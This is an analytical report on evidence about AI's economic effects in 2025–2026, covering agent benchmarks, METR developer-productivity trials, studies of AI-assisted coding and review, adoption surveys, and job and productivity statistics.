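Hanson's doubts about AI's near-term effects rest on a guess, made on Overcoming Bias, that smart people just have better brain hardware, which lets them apply the same inherited stock of methods faster and more reliably. The alternative is that they have a few general abilities that help them learn everything. If Hanson is right, an AI that became superhuman at mathematics and coding would not learn most other jobs much faster as a result, and developers would have to work on each field separately.

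The rise in the Remote Labor Index is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Its projects include a lot of design, video and audio work, and the success rate rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about thirteen months. Progress in coding can carry over to such work, because an agent that codes well can write code to control a 3D modelling program or edit a video. This may have contributed to the rise, since the Center for AI Safety tested the models in ordinary coding agents, adding little more than the ability to see the screen, click and type.

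Another possible explanation, which fits Hanson's view better, is that developers trained their models specifically on design and office work. The higher scores would then reflect how much effort they put into those fields. Tests on unfamiliar material can help separate the two explanations. Epoch tested models on Slay the Spire 2, a strategy video game released in 2026 that was less familiar to the models than the original. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of its games at the hardest setting, compared with about 95 percent for top human players. Some skill evidently carried over, but the test only covered transfer from one game to its sequel.

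Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model "almost" qualifies as artificial general intelligence. He defines this as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do on a computer, which is a much lower bar than strong AGI. Mollick notes that his definition excludes work with other people and the physical world, and therefore most actual jobs.

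Hanson could accept all of this and still expect AI to take decades to spread. The Remote Labor Index measures whether an agent could have done a project, so its score can rise without any client changing how they work. The index is evidence against Hanson's claim that skills stay in separate fields, but it doesn't show how fast firms reorganise.

### Is the gap closing?

The gap between AI and professionals is closing quickly on freelance projects. Agents fell short on 97.5 percent of them in October 2025 and on 58.7 percent in November 2026. The Epoch and GDPx results show that the gap remains large where the work requires finding information, using judgement or noticing one's own mistakes.

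Naam may still be right that performance on real work is falling further behind the benchmark trend. If time horizons grew tenfold in a year on tests but threefold on real work, agents would be far more useful by the end of the year, but the ratio of test horizons to real-work horizons would have more than tripled. Forecasts of job losses based directly on METR's curve would then be wrong by a growing margin, as would forecasts that assumed agents were not improving.

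Fable 5.2's score corresponds to about 99 of the 240 projects, but nobody has published how consistently it succeeds on the same ones. How much freelance work a client could hand over today depends on that consistency. Clients could learn which kinds of project to give it and check those less closely if it succeeded on the same 99 every time, but someone would have to check all 240 if a second run produced a different 99.

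## Studies of people working with AI

An AI agent that cannot finish a project alone may still help a person finish it sooner. To measure how much it helps, researchers must compare the work with similar work done without AI, or with older AI. This comparison has become harder as AI has improved.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

The best-known trial of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their mature open-source projects for an average of five years. They did 246 tasks between February and June 2025, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

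AI increased the time the programmers needed by 19 percent. They had expected it to cut the time by 24 percent, and even after finishing, they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent.

METR randomly chose the tasks on which programmers could use AI, so the slowdown can't be explained by weaker programmers choosing to use it. But the study had only 16 participants, and the confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent slower. People who already know a project well may also gain the least from an assistant without that knowledge.

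The models are long out of date, so the 19 percent figure is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The programmers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because so much of the newer evidence comes from asking people. In May 2026, for example, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubted the effect was that large.

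### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took the returning programmers 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9 percent slowdown, so neither result is firm evidence that AI saved time.

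METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger, because participants kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some programmers refused to take part at all, though this may be partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

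Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand and 10 percent less with AI, and two that take twenty hours each by hand and two with AI. AI halves the total, from 80 hours to 40. If the programmer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 10 percent. METR was somewhat reassured that only a minority of tasks seemed to be missing, but in this example leaving out two tasks of ten hides most of the effect.

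Timing the work had become difficult too. Some programmers started an AI agent on one task and did something else while they waited, so they could not say how many hours the first task had taken.

METR's next design avoids the refusals by giving everybody AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, or trains it further for a particular purpose. METR randomly gave each participant Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

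This is the difference between two AI models, and the gain over working without AI could be much larger. The measure may also magnify small improvements. Programmers usually find the easiest ways to speed up a script first, so if results with Opus 4.6 barely improved after the fifth hour, a slightly better model would seem to save several hours. The pilot, like the earlier trials, ends when the task does, so it leaves out the work of reviewing the faster script, fitting it into a product and persuading a customer to use it.

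### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output by the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

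The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the order was issued, but a developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with use, roughly doubling after nine months.

To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give gains of about 14 and 18 percent, both statistically uncertain. These methods assume that the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 would have happened anyway, so they probably understate an effect that grows with use.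 Because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, no method can settle the size of the effect.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, according to He and colleagues, so the developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The bill for Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, but that was only about $19 per pull request.

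Reviewers then had more work. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing them, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company increasingly relied on AI reviewers, which covered 19 percent of pull requests at first and 84 percent by the end. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

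Even so, developers did not undo a larger share of the changes. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't rule out slower damage. A team undoes a change only after somebody notices that it is bad, and fewer people were looking. Code that works today but is hard to understand or modify next year would not show up in this measure either.

The company was also enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending. Because these conditions were unusually favourable, He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, at least with the tools of that period. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. The difference resembles the one between new and old factories during electrification, although the newer repositories also used more modern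 programming languages and tools.

### From code to downloads

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures output at several stages, because a company can double its pull requests without selling more software. The paper combines public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal data on who used AI tools. Its sample includes more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026.

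The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They then compared how the two developers' activity changed. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

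| What they counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (sets of related changes, saved together) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose to 2.8 times their old level, which is the 180 percent increase in coding activity that reports of the study usually quote. Releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. This is even lower than the 0.5 in the Anthropic Institute's model, so the steps that still need people appear to constrain software output strongly.

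The extra releases do not seem to have attracted more users. Demirer and colleagues measured app use in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge by downloads or number of ratings. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, rapidly in two of the four stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. A growing share of new apps attract hardly any users. These apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

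Developers might adopt an AI tool just as they begin a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching adopters with developers whose activity had been similar over the previous twelve weeks, and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They also found that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption. These checks make a large bias less likely, but they don't replace random assignment.

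Counts of releases and app downloads could understate AI's benefits. A team that releases a new version every month will still release twelve a year if AI lets it put twice as many improvements into each. Downloads of new apps also leave out better versions of old apps and the software that companies write for their own use. So we can't conclude that software users gained only 30 percent, or nothing, although developers who wrote 17 times as much code clearly did not deliver 17 times as much software.

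### More ideas for scientists to check

Something similar may be happening in research. AI can suggest a hypothesis in minutes, but many experiments take as long as they did before. If AI suggests hypotheses faster than scientists can test them, the bottleneck will move to later stages, such as testing and checking.

A longer list of untested ideas can still be useful. A laboratory that runs ten experiments a year may learn more if it can choose from a hundred ideas instead of twenty, provided that somebody can tell which are the best.

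Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of how researchers use ChatGPT, which included a survey of 251 scientists. More than two-thirds of the scientists in the study used ChatGPT to generate or refine research ideas. Those surveyed estimated that it lets them do research tasks almost twice as fast, and that programming would take about three times as long without it. But about 45 percent said they have to spend time checking or correcting its answers. These scientists had volunteered for a free version of ChatGPT, so they were probably keener on AI than most. Their estimates may also be too high, since programmers in METR's study reported saving time when they had actually lost it.

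Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a more pessimistic version of the argument in *Could AI slow science?*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They write that the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while scientific progress stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to produce still more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam.

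Even if AI helps researchers produce ideas faster, testing can still limit progress in fields where it takes a laboratory, a telescope or a group of patients. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where AI can speed up testing too, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean.

### Why the gain shrinks along the way

A hypothetical software team writes 100 changes a week and can review 120 and test 150. If AI helps the team write 200, review limits it to finishing 120. Output rises by only 20 percent, and 80 unreviewed changes pile up every week. If AI then makes review fast enough to keep up, testing becomes the limit and output rises to 150. If customers want only 130 of those changes, the other 20 are worth very little.

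In one of the two software studies, the company with the doubling target got its extra code through review by letting AI check code that people no longer read. In the other, developers published the extra software in app stores, but few people used it.

AI can also help at the later stages, but so far the help seems incomplete. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found that 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but only 13 to 23 percent let it write review comments on its own. Using AI for review did not appear to remove the difficulty of reviewing so much code. The study can't establish cause and effect, because the developers with the most code to review may be the most likely to try AI.

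Bottlenecks change over time, though. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete tools raised releases by 10 percent, and that all three generations of tools together raised them by 30 percent. The company He and colleagues studied rebuilt its review process in less than a year, whereas Narayanan expects the reorganisation of work to take decades. But the company replaced only one step, and nobody yet knows whether the code it accepted will cause problems later.

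### What trials cannot show

Even in a perfect trial, "more productive" would be ambiguous, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose an analyst spends seven hours a day on work that AI can't speed up and one hour making a chart by hand. If AI makes charts ten times as fast, the same day's work takes 7.1 hours, so the analyst is about 1.13 times as fast at it. But because each chart now takes only six minutes, the analyst may spend two hours making twenty of them and six hours on everything else. That day's work would have taken 26 hours without AI, which suggests a speed-up of 3.25 times.

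The analyst never wanted twenty charts enough to make them by hand, so most are worth less than the first, and neither figure measures the gain in value. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) argues that this gain should generally lie between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new ones. Trials and surveys can therefore disagree widely even if everyone measures and reports accurately.

Trials also leave most of the workplace unchanged. When METR let a programmer use AI on one task and not on the next, the project kept the same reviewers, standards and plans. The trial could not measure what would happen if a firm hired different people, dropped half its meetings or sold a different product. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign whole firms to use AI or not and follow them for years, and the models would be obsolete before they finished. METR did study a whole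 company, Anthropic, but had no similar firm without AI for comparison.

In interviews for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, 16 experts who had worked on such studies said that standard methods assume the treatment stays the same, but AI systems, users' skills and what counts as working without AI all change rapidly. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was new, and the paper by Demirer and colleagues dates from May, so neither can show what people achieve with Fable 5.2.

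Multiplying the older results by the 1.8 from METR's pilot would not fill the gap, because the pilot covered only one stage of the work. If coding takes a third of a project's time and a newer model makes it 1.8 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.17 times as fast. The overall speedup would be larger if the model also sped up planning and review, and smaller if the extra code created more to check. A company could measure the overall effect by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of its teams and counting the features that customers were still using six months later.

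## How widely and how intensively AI is used

AI's effect on an economy depends on how much it helps its users, how many people use it, and how much of their work they use it for. Figures for AI use in 2026 range from 16 percent of US employees to 89 percent of the organisations in an international survey. Most of these figures are compatible because they count different things.

### People, firms and profits

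Suppose an economy has ten firms. One employs 910 people, and the other nine employ ten each. Only the large firm uses AI, and half its staff use it at least occasionally and a tenth use it every day. Then 10 percent of firms use AI and 91 percent of workers are at a firm that uses it, but only 46 percent of workers use it themselves and 9 percent use it daily.

AI use is also uneven across American firms. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most, and they employ 56 percent of workers despite making up less than 1 percent of all firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025, which found that 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 percent of workers had an employer that used AI.

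Firm size explains only part of this spread. The 18 percent comes from a Census Bureau survey, and weighting firms by number of employees raises it to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). That is still far below the 78 percent from a survey of executives. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report using AI, while businesses answering the Census Bureau may think it is asking only about substantial use.

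The wording of survey questions also affects reported use. Until November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in "any of its business functions", and reported use in manufacturing more than doubled with the change. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, and by December 2026 it had reached 25 percent, according to International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Given this growth, the conclusion of Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* that business adoption was stagnating, which relied partly on the old question, has not held up.

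Other organisations measure AI use differently. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how often employees use AI. For *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked people about their organisation's use of AI and its effect on operating profit. OpenAI counts its own users, and its latest figures are more than 1.2 billion weekly active ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paying users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

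| Source | What it counts | Who is in the sample | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | AI use in any business function in the past two weeks | US businesses, most of them small | 25% |
| Gallup | Employees' use of AI in their own role | US employees in a randomly recruited panel | 53% a few times a year or more, 32% a few times a week or more, 16% daily |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Regular use in at least one business function | 1,719 respondents worldwide | 89% |
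| Tinkoff and colleagues | Any contribution from AI to operating profit | The same respondents | 37% |
| IT之家 | People who use ChatGPT in a given week | OpenAI's users worldwide | More than 1.2 billion |

McKinsey's 89 percent is much higher than the Census Bureau's 25 percent partly because the two surveys had different kinds of respondents. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026). Surveys of unusual groups of small firms can also find very high use. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that figure for small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs support programme, but only 18 percent of the AI users among them had fully integrated it into their core operations.

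The share of McKinsey's respondents who reported any effect of AI on profit was about the same as in 2025, although their organisations were using AI more. That share would not change if a firm's gain from AI grew from 1 to 4 percent of its profit. But the share reporting a significant effect of at least 5 percent was also flat, at about 6 percent, as of mid-2026.

Gains from AI can also go to customers rather than to firms' profits. If every accounting firm used AI to cut its costs by a tenth, competition might force them all to cut their prices, and none would earn more than before. Flat profits therefore show that few firms have gained much for themselves, but AI could still have produced large gains for customers.

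### Wide but shallow use

Daily use is growing faster than occasional use. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) reported that 45 percent of US employees used AI at least a few times a year in August 2025, and 10 percent used it daily. A year later, the first figure had risen by about a sixth and the second by more than half. Even so, many people who say they use AI at work rarely use it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), based on a household survey, found that 30 percent of these workers had not used it in the previous week.

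By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the survey's generative AI questions, have the most detailed data on what workers use AI for. They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones AI regularly helped them complete (St. Louis Fed, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026).

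In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks were done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. Even in the occupations with the highest use, workers in the same job used AI for different parts of it. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more tasks, so use may deepen as people gain experience, even if nobody new adopts it. But experienced users may also have had more use for AI to begin with.

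### From hours of use to output

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) also estimated how much this use could add to output. They asked people in August 2024 how often and for how long they used generative AI at work, and concluded that it assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all US work hours. They then assumed that it made people 25 percent more productive during those hours, the median result of five randomised studies.

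gain in output per hour = share of hours assisted × productivity gain in those hours

This gives a gain of between 0.125 and 0.875 percent. Narayanan used these figures in his slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay to show how little people were using generative AI, despite the headline that 40 percent of American adults had taken it up.

The estimate is out of date because people now use AI much more. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026) reports that workers used AI in 6.3 percent of work hours in the second quarter of 2026. The survey now also asks how many more hours people would have needed to do the same work without AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts these extra hours at 2.17 percent of all work hours, which implies that the work done with AI would have taken 34 percent longer without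 it.

| Estimate | Hours assisted | Gain in those hours | More output per hour overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, low | 0.5% | 25% | 0.125% |
| August 2024, high | 3.5% | 25% | 0.875% |
| Mid-2026, same assumed gain | 6.3% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Mid-2026, workers' own estimates | 6.3% | 34% | 2.2% |

Time savings from AI raise the level of productivity once, so growth depends on how fast the savings increase. Reported savings rose from 1.41 percent of work hours in late 2024 to 2.17 percent 18 months later. If people turned all the saved time into output, AI would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. That is about seven times Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year, but far too little to produce double-digit growth.

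Workers may not turn all the time they save with AI into output. A worker who finishes a report an hour early and takes a longer lunch has saved time, but the firm produces no more than before. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* warns that the gains may not immediately appear in productivity statistics. Workers may also overestimate how much time they save, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

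Other features of the survey could make the gain look too small. The highest possible answer is "more than 4" hours a week, so someone who saves twenty hours gives the same answer as someone who saves five. The question is also about doing the same work without AI, so it leaves out better decisions and work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. And an agent that works overnight may take up only a few minutes of its user's day. As more people use agents, hours of human use will become a poorer guide to how much work AI does.

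### Is AI spreading unusually fast?

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI passed a billion users less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues report that 39.5 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, while the internet took two years to reach 20 percent and the personal computer took three.

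Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons ignore how intensively people use a technology and what it costs. A family that bought a computer in 1984 spent a lot of money and probably meant to use it often. Someone can try a free chatbot on a phone with almost no commitment, so the same percentage of users represents less use.

In a February 2025 revision of their paper, Bick and colleagues found that 27 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. In 1984, three years after IBM released its personal computer, 25 percent of workers used a computer. AI was slightly ahead of the computer at work, and its lead was much larger at home, where low cost and ease of use probably helped most.

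The AI Futures Project replies that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It prefers to look at how much people are willing to pay, which it says is growing at a historically fast rate. OpenAI's later figures support this. Between February and December 2026, its weekly users rose by a third, from over 900 million to over 1.2 billion, while its paying users rose by about 70 percent, from about 59 million to more than 100 million. Still, only about one in twelve weekly users was paying in December.

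AI use also varies widely between countries. The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, says that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

### Who sets the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They and their colleagues compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will commit another crime or a parent will mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind modern chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety concerns, since complex models are harder to understand and test. But an agency might also keep a simple method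 because a complex one predicts no better.

The AI Futures Project argues that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, while the pace of adoption "will be determined by the most aggressive." Professionals can start using a chatbot without waiting for a purchasing committee. The project cites surveys in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, and 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. These percentages, like those for businesses, depend on who answered and what counted as use.

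Employers seem to matter more than this argument implies. In the August 2024 survey, 27 percent of workers said their employer encouraged them to use generative AI. Of these workers, 83 percent used it, compared with 7 percent of those whose employer did not encourage it. So about four in five people who used AI at work had an employer who encouraged them. Bick, Blandin and colleagues also found in *Mind the Gap* that adoption in Europe and the United States is closely linked to employers' encouragement. Part of this link may arise because employers are most likely to encourage AI in jobs where it is obviously useful. Encouragement can be as little as an email from a manager, so a worker may have it long before the firm changes any procedure.

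Even if the boldest users adopt AI first, they do not always set the pace for others. If one law firm uses AI to halve its price for drafting contracts, its rivals have to follow or lose clients. A judge who works faster puts no such pressure on judges in other courts, because they do not lose cases to her. Sometimes a few adopters are enough by themselves, as the AI Futures Project believes is true of AI companies, governments and armed forces. The argument is therefore strongest for competitive businesses and a few powerful organisations, and weakest for public services.

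### Doctors and hospitals

Medicine has both cautious institutions and professionals who can use a chatbot on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a failure in medicine is the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals that know this history have good reason to test new tools slowly.

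Bengio and colleagues report that AI for healthcare often takes three to five years after the research results appear to first reach clinical use, compared with one to four years for coding tools. Full adoption takes longer. Medical research results in general take 17 years on average to become part of routine practice, according to *Issues and Challenges in Applications of Artificial Intelligence to Nuclear Medicine* (2022).

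Individual doctors have moved much faster. The AI Futures Project cites a study from about 2024 in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A doctor on its team, who works in the San Francisco Bay Area, found that figure plausible and described colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking the AI to point out problems. Most of this use lacked hospital approval, and it required no installation.

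But chatbots have not spread evenly through medical work. The St. Louis Fed reports that only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries use AI, although a common measure of which jobs suit AI predicts 61 percent. Workers also use AI to prescribe treatments much less than such measures predict, and the Fed's economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. These findings need not contradict the 76 percent figure. A doctor who has asked ChatGPT about a difficult case a few times would count as a user in one survey, but would not say in the other that AI regularly helps with prescribing.

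The AI Futures Project is right that a cautious hospital cannot keep AI out of its doctors' decisions, but as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, those doctors cannot reorganise the hospital. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may catch a dangerous mistake, but the hospital still needs the doctor for every appointment. To treat many more patients with the same staff, it would have to let software handle some appointments alone, and regulators, insurers and patients would have to agree. Better AI might persuade them sooner. Bengio and colleagues find that experts disagree about whether today's delays will last.

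## What the statistics on jobs and output show

Spending on data centres and chips shows up almost at once in national statistics on investment and prices. The effects of using AI on how much people produce and how many workers employers need are harder to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve looked for both kinds of effect. The Federal Reserve published the paper in November, but they did most of the analysis in June.

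Carollo and colleagues found that building AI has had large effects. Investment in data centres has climbed sharply, and so have the prices of memory chips and other things that data centres need. Software prices have risen too, and together these price increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. The effects of using AI are small so far. The effects on jobs are also mixed, with some signs of an effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Productivity growth has picked up, but probably for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI. They nonetheless expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and think most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

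Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anybody later does useful work with it. The investment boom is therefore good evidence of what companies expect from AI, but not of what its users have gained.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the best-known study of AI's effect on jobs, uses payroll records from ADP, a company that processes pay for American employers. The researchers rank occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI, then follow employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extended the results to June 2026. By then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and risen about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations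 was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. This gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Employment of young people fell mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. Base pay hardly changed. The declines were mainly in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI tends to help people do them. The researchers think beginners are vulnerable because they rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well.

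Young people's employment in exposed occupations can fall 19 percent behind their employment in other occupations without a 19 percent loss of work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If ten leave exposed occupations for other jobs, the numbers become 90 and 110, a gap of 18 percent, although everyone is still employed. About half of the gap in the payroll data comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the gap measures a shift between kinds of job rather than a rise in youth unemployment.

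The effect is also too small to see in national totals. About 7 percent of the 4.6 million workers in the data are early in their careers, according to 陳's *AI正衝擊年輕軟體開發人員 研究揭「不被淘汰」關鍵*. If two-fifths of them are in exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall among that group equals about half a percent of all jobs, spread over three and a half years. Among workers of all ages, employment in the year to April 2026 fell by 0.2 percent in highly exposed occupations and rose by 0.1 percent in less exposed ones.

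Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys.

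A more serious problem concerns the earlier version's main safeguard, which was to adjust for each firm's overall hiring in case exposed workers simply worked for firms that were cutting back on everyone. With that adjustment, the researchers still found a relative decline of 16 percent, as Diario de León's *El empleo juvenil cae un 16% en las profesiones más expuestas* reports. After they improved their data processing, such estimates still showed a decline but depended more on how they set up the calculation. The evidence for the raw gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI explains it.

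Other evidence is mixed. Diario de León describes a second study, which found that total employment of American programmers has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release, and that a slowdown in the industries that hire them does not explain this. In Sweden, the share of new programming graduates from vocational colleges who found work fell from 90 to 69 percent in three years, according to Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*. But an October 2025 analysis by Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of occupations was already shifting before ChatGPT, as Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* reports. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature, but *What is really happening to jobs?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute SIEPR, says AI may be partly responsible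 for new graduates' difficulties.

If AI is closing off entry-level jobs, much of the harm will come later. Realtid describes an argument from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta that people learn a profession by doing beginners' tasks. A firm that stops hiring junior lawyers in 2026 saves money immediately but may lack experienced ones in 2036. That loss would not appear in employment or productivity figures until then.

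### Danish workers who use chatbots

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared changes in earnings and hours between people who did and did not use chatbots, and also used differences in employers' policies on AI. They found no significant effect on either outcome in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time.

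The official records make this result unusually precise, but it concerns the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which, unlike current agents, could not take over long tasks. The method could also miss some kinds of harm. If clients needed fewer accountants because of AI, those who used chatbots and those who did not might lose the same amount of work, and comparing them would not reveal the loss. The survey would also leave out people who never got a first job.

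The Danish and American results are compatible, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little change in pay and no gap for experienced workers. The open question is what has happened to beginners, which the payroll study is better suited to measure.

### Output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour at American businesses outside farming grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947.

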